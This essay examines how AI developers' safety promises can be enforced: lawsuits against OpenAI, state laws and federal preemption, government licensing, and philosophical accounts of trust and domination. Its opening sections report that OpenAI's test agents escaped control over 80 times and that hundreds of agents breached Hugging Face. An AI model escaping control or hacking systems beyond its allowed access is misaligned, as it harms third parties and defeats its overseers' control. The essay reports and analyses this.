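In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing experimental models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. He also says it failed to follow its own internal policies. If he wins on this point, the court will have treated a company's voluntary safety assurances as statements customers and the public were entitled to rely on. The nuisance claim could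 succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven unfair practice, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total fines depend on how the court counts violations. If it found that OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it had each committed 80, the fines would be only $400,000, but they could be enormous if it counted every customer misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than a fine of either size.

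OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI's objection to being singled out has some force, because Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents, but neither had reported anything on the scale of a two-and-a-half-day attack by hundreds of agents.

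The investigation has shown what legal powers can add to voluntary disclosure. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The two figures may use different definitions, but the public would probably not have learned the higher one without an investigation. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If he is right, a company can resist even a legal demand for some time.

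A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on September 29, alleging that its agents' breach of Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law. The suit relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The nonprofit wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

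That law removes one excuse, but the nonprofit still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before they reached Hugging Face, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says it learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That account may help OpenAI against a charge of knowing misconduct, but it makes the company's monitoring look worse in Bonta's case. The nonprofit may also have to show that it has the right to sue over an attack on someone else's computers.

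No ruling had been reported in either suit by late November. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta's November 22 newsletter, which repeated his accusations but announced no progress in court.

### Other laws that can reach a broken promise

Every US state has a law against deceptive business practices. In June 2026, Florida used its law to sue OpenAI and Altman personally, alleging they concealed ChatGPT's dangers. The suit also claims negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Boone counts at least eight states that were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users when California filed its case. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat,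 so this kind of enforcement doesn't depend on one party.

These laws are better at punishing lies than broken promises. A company that sincerely promised to pause and later changed its mind did not necessarily deceive anyone when it made the promise. Courts also tend to dismiss vague claims, such as "we take safety seriously", as sales talk. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to make few promises and keep them vague. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

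Securities law protects investors, who can sue if a company misleads them about something important and they lose money as a result. But suppose a company secretly skips its safety tests, launches early and makes a large profit. Its shareholders may have no losses to sue over, even if the model has put everyone else in danger. American law also gives companies some protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings, and most safety promises are about the future.

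A contract is the most direct way to make a promise enforceable, but normally only the parties to it can sue, and the public is not a party to a safety framework. A large customer could insist on a clause requiring outside tests before each new release, and a court could then enforce it. But the customer could agree to waive the clause for a discount, without consulting others the model might harm.

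### When the regulator is the problem

The Trump administration's oversight of AI has many of the faults critics find in companies' self-regulation. The June 2026 executive order made government testing of new models voluntary, but the government has used other means to decide who can access a model.

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. CSIS describes the directive as applying to non-US citizens, but it forced Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in all but name.

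There is a reasonable case for acting quickly, because Anthropic's Mythos model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and waiting for Congress might have meant acting too late. But a legal licensing system would normally include published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

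Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally. Anthropic, which Trump's officials regard as hostile, received an order, while OpenAI, which has better relations with them, received a request. The difference looks like favoritism, but the officials may have been more worried about what Anthropic's models could do, and OpenAI still had to restrict its launch. Suspecting favoritism is still reasonable, because a federal judge found in August that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute.

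Secret rules can also weaken companies' promises. A company that doesn't know what officials will object to has a reason to please them generally, perhaps by dropping a limit on military use or keeping quiet about a danger. An honest regulator would then get less reliable information, and companies would be more likely to obey a dishonest one.

State officials can have political motives too. Attorneys general are elected in most states, and many later run for higher office, so they may choose to sue a famous defendant over a more dangerous one. Courts can restrain them, but slowly. By the time a judge decides whether OpenAI misled the public in 2026, the company will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

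### The effort to block state laws

The federal government may also stop states from enforcing their laws. SB 53 became "a top target in Washington" as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The White House challenged such laws through Trump's December 2025 order, and in March 2026 it asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws it considers burdensome.

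Supporters of preemption have a serious argument, but the larger danger is that Congress will override the state laws and put very little in their place. Supporters point out that AI models cross state lines, so California's rules in effect apply to users in Texas, who can't vote for California's legislators. If 50 states wrote different rules, the cost of following them all would also burden small companies most. But SB 53 largely spares small companies, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois are alike in most respects. SB 53 also allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard.

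SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A friendly administration might therefore be able to excuse a company from some of its duties under the law by writing a contract that contradicts them.

The companies have taken different positions on state laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, though it would prefer a national standard. xAI sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. OpenAI asked for federal preemption in March 2025 and opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have sincerely changed its mind, but it also had an obvious need to look responsible at the time. Its lobbying on specific amendments, and on any federal bill that would override them, will be better evidence of its sincerity.

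### Checks that trust neither side

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, recommends a "trust but verify" approach. The past year suggests that verification should cover the government as well as the companies.

Independent audits are an obvious place to start, but the auditor should not depend on the company for its next contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These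 auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, although few people are qualified to audit them yet.

Developers and officials should also have to publish their evidence. SB 53 lets a company redact a document if it explains what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. Legislators could apply the same rule to audit reports and to the government's decisions about releases. If the Commerce Department had to publish its criteria and defend each restriction before a judge, it would be harder for the department to punish a critic, and a company with a good case could win without an ally in the White House.

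Finally, more than one authority should be able to enforce the rules. Congress did this for children's online privacy by setting a single national standard that both the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce. A similar law for frontier AI would spare companies 50 sets of rules, and a president who wanted to excuse an ally from a safety promise would also have to persuade the states not to sue.

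## Is it right to rely on what developers say they intend?

Courts and regulators can only enforce existing rules, and no general federal law specifies when an American developer must pause its work. People therefore still depend on what developers say they will do, for example, when a chief executive promises to pause development if a model proves dangerous. Philosophers have studied when it is reasonable to depend on someone in this way, and whether it is fair to people who have no choice.

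### Trusting the promise or counting on it

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), separates trust from reliance. We trust people when we depend on their goodwill toward us, but we can rely on their habits or fears even if they have no goodwill toward us. Immanuel Kant's neighbors used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Her example of a shopkeeper is closer to an AI company. If someone has poisoned food in a shop, customers may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profits to make him take precautions. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as keeping them safe doesn't reduce his profits.

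By this account, people who expect the executive to pause for fear of a lawsuit are relying on the executive, while people who expect a pause because the executive cares about them are trusting. Baier adds that proper trust should survive both sides becoming aware of it. A safety promise can fail this test when a company knows that the public expects a pause and that a footnote lets it carry on, because the company then benefits from trust that would not survive a careful reading of the promise.

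In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), Russell Hardin argues that trust rests on interests. On his account, I trust you because you want our relationship to continue and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. A customer who spends $50 million a year on a company's models could, in this sense, trust the company's promise to pause. Someone who has never bought anything from the company has much less reason to. Even the large customer should worry if the next model would earn the company so much that it no longer needed its old customers. Some scholars deny that Hardin's kind of trust is trust. Farrell's *Trust, Distrust, and Power* cites Lawrence Becker's view that it ultimately amounts to knowledge and power.

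For Katherine Hawley, trust differs from reliance because it involves a commitment, whatever the motive behind it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with someone who always brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may count on the leftovers, but has no right to complain if there are none one day, unless the person had promised to share. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) takes a similar view of politicians, arguing that we mainly judge what they are committed to and whether they are doing it. A critic who thinks a tech executive is cynical can therefore still hold them to a promise about AI.

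Hawley's view makes the wording of a promise very important. PC Gamer quotes an early Anthropic statement that the company's safety system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause" training in some circumstances. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a roadmap of safety plans that it called public goals rather than "hard commitments". Missing a goal does not break a promise, so a company that sets goals asks for less trust than one that makes promises.

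*Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) reports that Hawley also doubted that we can trust groups, rather than just rely on them. If she was right, people may be able to trust the executive who promises a pause but only rely on the company that has to carry it out, which may have a different executive by then.

Onora O'Neill calls the aim of having more trust in society "stupid", because people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings had too much of it. In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), she argues that trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. An executive who promises to pause development therefore needs more than good intentions, because even an entirely honest executive will carry on if the company's tests miss the danger.

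O'Neill's approach is the most useful of the four for the public, because people can gather evidence about a company's record and skill without knowing anyone's intentions. It also gives a reason to be wary of campaigns to "build trust" in AI. As she said in the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, misplaced trust is valuable only to people who want to dupe others. But she doesn't think checks can replace trust. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, she argues that measures to stop people from betraying trust must themselves depend on trust at some point. If an auditor examines the executive's tests, for example, the public has to trust the auditor.

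### Is it enough for a powerful company to mean well?

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. In his sense, one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, which roughly means at will, without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions. His central example is a slave with a kindly master. Even if the master never gives a harsh order, the slave is luckier than most slaves but no freer, because the master could give one at any time.

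Pettit's argument also applies to AI. If a developer could release a catastrophically dangerous model and nobody could stop it, everyone the model might harm lives partly at the developer's mercy, even if the chief executive sincerely intends never to release it. According to Pettit's argument, better evidence of that intention would make people somewhat safer but no freer. To be freer, they would need some power to contest the decision to release the model.

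An obvious reply is that everyone in a complex society depends on experts. Baier points out that we trust pilots, drivers and doctors with our bodily safety with hardly a thought. If such dependence makes us unfree, then nobody in a modern country is free, and AI companies are not a special case.

But people can depend on someone without being at their mercy. A patient can usually get a second opinion before an operation and sue after it, and a licensing board can end the surgeon's career. The surgeon has a lot of discretion but must answer for how they use it. Pettit can accept this kind of dependence, so the reply limits which AI decisions his argument counts against but doesn't defeat it.

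AI developers, somewhat like surgeons, face outside checks. Customers can leave, states can sue, and California can fine a large developer that ignores its own safety framework. These checks work reasonably well for harms that a company can put right afterward, but much less well for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit does little for people who have died and the developer still decides how much risk is too much. The domination argument is therefore strongest for decisions that nobody can reverse.

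A government official who can block a model for unpublished reasons also has arbitrary power over the company and the people who would have used the model. If Congress gave that official the power to order a pause, the public would depend on the official's goodwill instead of the executive's, unless courts or legislators could challenge the decision. O'Neill says there is no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians, but we can still prefer several guardians who can overrule one another to a single one with good intentions.

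### Why intentions might still matter

Rules written in advance don't cover everything. Baier thinks that when we entrust something to people, we usually give them some discretion over how to look after it. She notes that even a child taking a letter to the mailbox may need some judgment, because the authorities in Washington sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day.

AI developers face much stranger surprises. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in 2023, it left the safeguards for its highest danger levels largely undefined because it didn't know what models several generations away would need. Anthropic says that when its tests later gave ambiguous results, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company in more of a hurry could have decided from the same results that it didn't need them, so the character of the people in charge matters in cases like this.

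Regulators may also know too little to help, or act too slowly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. *The AI power paradox*, an earlier essay on the website of Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, warned that governments would find it "almost impossible" to make relevant rules at a reasonable pace. That was too pessimistic, since California, New York and the European Union have all made rules for frontier developers, though California's did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Leaders of AI companies also have an interest in persuading people that governments can't keep up. But when a regulator is slow, or influenced by the companies it regulates, the public is better off if the developers have scruples.

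### Why intentions are a poor foundation

Outsiders can rarely observe intentions directly, and even expensive gestures often have a commercial explanation. A company's intentions can also change when its people do. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, was not at the company when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky could therefore drop them without changing his mind. An outsider who correctly judged that the people who wrote the original policy were sincere would still have been wrong to predict that the company would keep those commitments.

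Competition also affects which leaders remain at the frontier. Suppose half of all AI companies have leaders who would accept money from a dictator and half have leaders who would refuse. Suppose also that companies that accept have a 60 percent chance of staying at the frontier, while those that refuse have a 20 percent chance. Three-quarters of the companies still at the frontier would then have leaders who accepted. After three choices with the same odds, the figure would be about 96 percent. This would happen without any leader becoming less principled, because companies whose leaders refuse are more likely to fall behind.

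The odds are invented, and the effect would be weaker if customers and researchers rewarded principled companies, as some did when Anthropic defied the Pentagon. But executives do describe this kind of pressure. An Anthropic executive said the company dropped its pledge to pause because it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Considering character makes sense when choosing an employer or a supplier, since someone will have to make decisions that no rule covers. But a legislature that gives up a law because today's executives seem decent is also betting that their successors will be decent and that competition won't make any of them behave worse.

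### The former directors' argument

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley reached a similar conclusion from experience, six months after they lost their seats on OpenAI's board. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024), they wrote that they had joined with cautious optimism about the company's experiment in self-governance, but came to believe that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that if any company could have made it work, it was OpenAI, and they called on governments to start building effective regulation immediately.

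Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's new board, and fellow director Larry Summers replied in the same magazine that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). They also cited an outside review, which found that the old board had not dismissed Altman over the pace of development or over what he had told investors and customers.

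The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called this a straw man because the old board had complained about Altman's candor and had never claimed an immediate safety problem. He was right that these are different complaints. Altman's openness with new directors is also weak evidence of how he had treated the old ones.

More importantly, the reply barely addresses the argument about incentives. Even if Altman had been honest with every director, investors and staff would still have had billions of dollars at stake. Taylor and Summers also agreed that AI needs effective regulation, so the two sides disagreed more about Altman than about policy.

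A better objection is that Toner and McCauley generalized from one company. A board that had explained itself to staff might have won, and other companies might do better than OpenAI. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, whose work Lawfare discusses, argues that the internal teams meant to restrain a company will be swept away unless something in its basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive, which leaves open the possibility that some structure could work.

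### Is it better for careful people to build it?

Many people who fear AI work at companies that build it, and Amodei has given the fullest defense of this choice. He argues that how dangerous AI is depends on how developers build it, and that several companies and countries will build it whatever any one company does. He concludes that a careful company can reduce the total risk by developing safety methods that others can copy and by showing that a company can be cautious and still succeed commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "middle way" between building too fast and leaving the technology to authoritarian powers.

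Amodei calls the process a "Race to the Top", and part of it works through hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He insists that "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

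There is some evidence that AI companies copy one another's safety measures. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. They might have done so anyway, since governments were asking for such frameworks. Companies can also follow one another in loosening commitments, and by 2026 all three had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

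Amodei admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other developers' safety standards but also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is drawing others into two races at once, one to improve safety and one to advance AI. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", and especially because it could set an example from second place. He also suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice mainly because they want a job at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much recruits care about it.

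Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10 percent without a careful company like Anthropic. If the company's example makes everyone's models safer and cuts the risk by a fifth, the chance falls to 8 percent. If its presence also speeds up the race enough to raise that risk by a quarter, the chance returns to 10 percent and the company has not reduced the risk overall. Nobody has measured either effect, so people who agree on every known fact can still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

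The argument also assumes that others will build the technology regardless. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) rejects Amodei's view that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. If he is right that a deal may be possible, a company that treats the race as inevitable could be making it more likely.

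Even a company that does reduce the risk has made a decision for other people. Baier describes a babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because they think it would look better. The babysitter means well but is still untrustworthy, because nobody entrusted them with the decor. Customers trust Anthropic with their data and their work, but few have asked it to decide how quickly the world should get superhuman machines. Amodei seems to take this objection seriously, since he wants governments to help set the pace.

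### Dealing with leaders one distrusts

The argument that careful developers should be the ones building powerful AI can also be used to justify political bargains. In his July 2025 memo about raising money from Qatar and the Emirates, Amodei conceded to staff that the plan would "enrich dictators". He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI so that authoritarians could not overpower them. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports his reason for the change, which was that the Middle East had $100 billion or more in available capital and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he added, according to The American Bazaar.

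This reasoning could excuse almost anything. If the world is safer when Anthropic is at the frontier, then anything that keeps Anthropic there makes the world safer, including a donation to a president it distrusts or the removal of an expensive safeguard. To justify a particular bargain, a company would have to show that it needs the bargain to stay where its caution makes a difference, and that it isn't giving up that caution in return. It should also say in advance what it would refuse, because otherwise it can find each new compromise necessary.

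The Gulf investment does only moderately well by these standards. Amodei said refusing the money would make Anthropic's position harder, but not impossible. The money doesn't directly weaken safety practices, and a minority investor gains much less power than a government that owns the models or the chips. But an investor the company may need again has some influence even without votes. Anthropic had also declined Saudi money earlier, and a limit that changes when a company needs more capital gives no reassurance about the next limit it sets. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the decision as a retreat from the company's founding ethics.

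Amodei deserves some credit for telling his staff plainly what was wrong with the plan. But the message was private, and the public learned of it from a leak.

Altman has made a different case for engagement, based on democracy. In March 2026, during the Pentagon dispute, he said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms, which Fortune (2026) took as an indirect criticism of Anthropic. His argument has some merit, since voters chose the president, and a chief executive who obeyed only governments they liked would be claiming a power no voter gave them.

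Yet democratic norms require less than executives sometimes offer. They require a company to obey the law and accept court rulings, but not to sign every contract, and they don't require anyone to donate to a super PAC. A company that refuses a contract and challenges the government in court is still using democratic institutions. Altman's argument also doesn't justify deals with Gulf monarchies, whose people did not elect their rulers.

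Critics of such deals often accuse executives of complicity, which usually means knowingly helping someone else do wrong. Dealing with a bad leader isn't enough. A company that pays its taxes or sells a government payroll software contributes little to any particular abuse, while one that knowingly supplies targeting software for unlawful strikes contributes a great deal. Gulf investment falls between these cases. The rulers were already rich, so Anthropic's profits may not enable any abuse they couldn't have paid for anyway, but Amodei knew whom he would be enriching.

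Executives are responsible for the deals they make with political leaders, even if they can argue that someone else would have made them. If that's true, they may cause less harm, but they are no more innocent than a person who buys a stolen car that someone else would have bought. Depending on a leader's goodwill can also make an executive less honest, because it gives them a reason to stay quiet about that leader's mistakes. The public then loses a warning from someone well placed to give it.

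### What a company owes when it withdraws a promise

Baier (1994), in *The possibility of sustaining trust*, says it is uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave moral wrong, and counts breaking a promise as one such betrayal. But not every disappointment is a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that many philosophers have misread Baier on this point, because she wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". An executive who makes a safety promise while planning to drop it betrays the people who believe it, but one who promises sincerely, changes course after learning something new and explains why openly may only let them down.

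Breaking a promise can be right. If you miss lunch with a friend to take an injured stranger to the hospital, you've done the right thing, but you still owe your friend an explanation. Anthropic believes that pausing while other developers continue could make the world less safe. Even if that is true, the company still owes something to the people who relied on its pledge.

A company that changes a promise owes the people who relied on it at least enough notice to respond, which they don't get if it announces the change on the day it takes effect. A researcher might need three months to find another job, and a legislature might need a year to pass a law covering what the promise covered.

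A company that drops a promise should also explain why, as Anthropic did in detail. The reasons let people judge whether the company is likely to drop its other promises too. If it dropped one because rivals were catching up, for instance, people should put less trust in every other promise that would slow it down.

A company that withdraws a commitment sometimes owes people more than notice and reasons. Mowshowitz asks how much Anthropic benefited from other people's reliance on its commitments, which seems the right question. American courts sometimes compensate people who reasonably relied on a promise and lost out as a result, even without a contract. By the same logic, a company that used a safety pledge to recruit staff and then withdrew it should at least let those who leave over the change keep the shares they have earned and speak freely about their reasons.

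It is harder to say how the company could make up for the public's loss. Money makes little sense, but the company could replace the lost protection with another that serves the same purpose. In September 2026, seven months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November the company had begun working with such evaluators.

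This is a substantial replacement for the old pledge in one respect, because the pledge gave outsiders no way to see whether Anthropic was approaching the point where it had to stop. But the evaluators can't order a pause, and Anthropic could withdraw their access just as it withdrew the pledge. Amodei wants governments to require the same access at other frontier companies, and a law that also covered Anthropic would address the risk that it withdraws access.

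### People who never agreed to rely on it

A company can harm people who never relied on its safety commitments. Most people in the world have never read a safety framework, so a company can't betray their trust in one or owe them an explanation for that betrayal. Hugging Face became the target of OpenAI's models, and this did not depend on whether it believed what OpenAI had said about safe testing.

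These bystanders have a claim not to be exposed to serious danger without a say, and a company cannot cancel it by rewriting its policy, because the claim doesn't depend on any promise. An abandoned promise can even support their case. If a company once thought a safeguard was necessary before training a powerful model, and has learned nothing since to suggest that the danger is smaller, bystanders can reasonably ask why they should now bear the risk.

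The best defense of exposing bystanders to AI's risks without their consent is that they would also share the benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, delay will also cause deaths, most of them among bystanders. But a doctor may not give a stranger an experimental drug without consent, even if it will probably help. Similarly, the prospect of a benefit gives AI developers a reason to ask for people's consent but does not allow them to proceed without it.

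Nobody can ask eight billion people individually for permission, and if each of them had a veto, even a power station could not be built. Societies usually deal with this through laws on how much risk is acceptable and liability for resulting harm. Amodei accepts both in principle. He writes that "society must have a say" in how people use AI. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he also argues that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Unlike a promise to customers, liability protects people who have never heard of the company.

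These remedies work best for people in the countries where developers are based. Someone in Kenya can't vote in California and would find it expensive to sue there. A catastrophe could also leave a company owing far more than it could pay. Amodei's plan includes coordination between governments worldwide, but Lifland complains that his November essay mentions it sparingly. Most people a dangerous model could harm live outside the United States, so that coordination matters more to them than a chief executive's promises to Americans.
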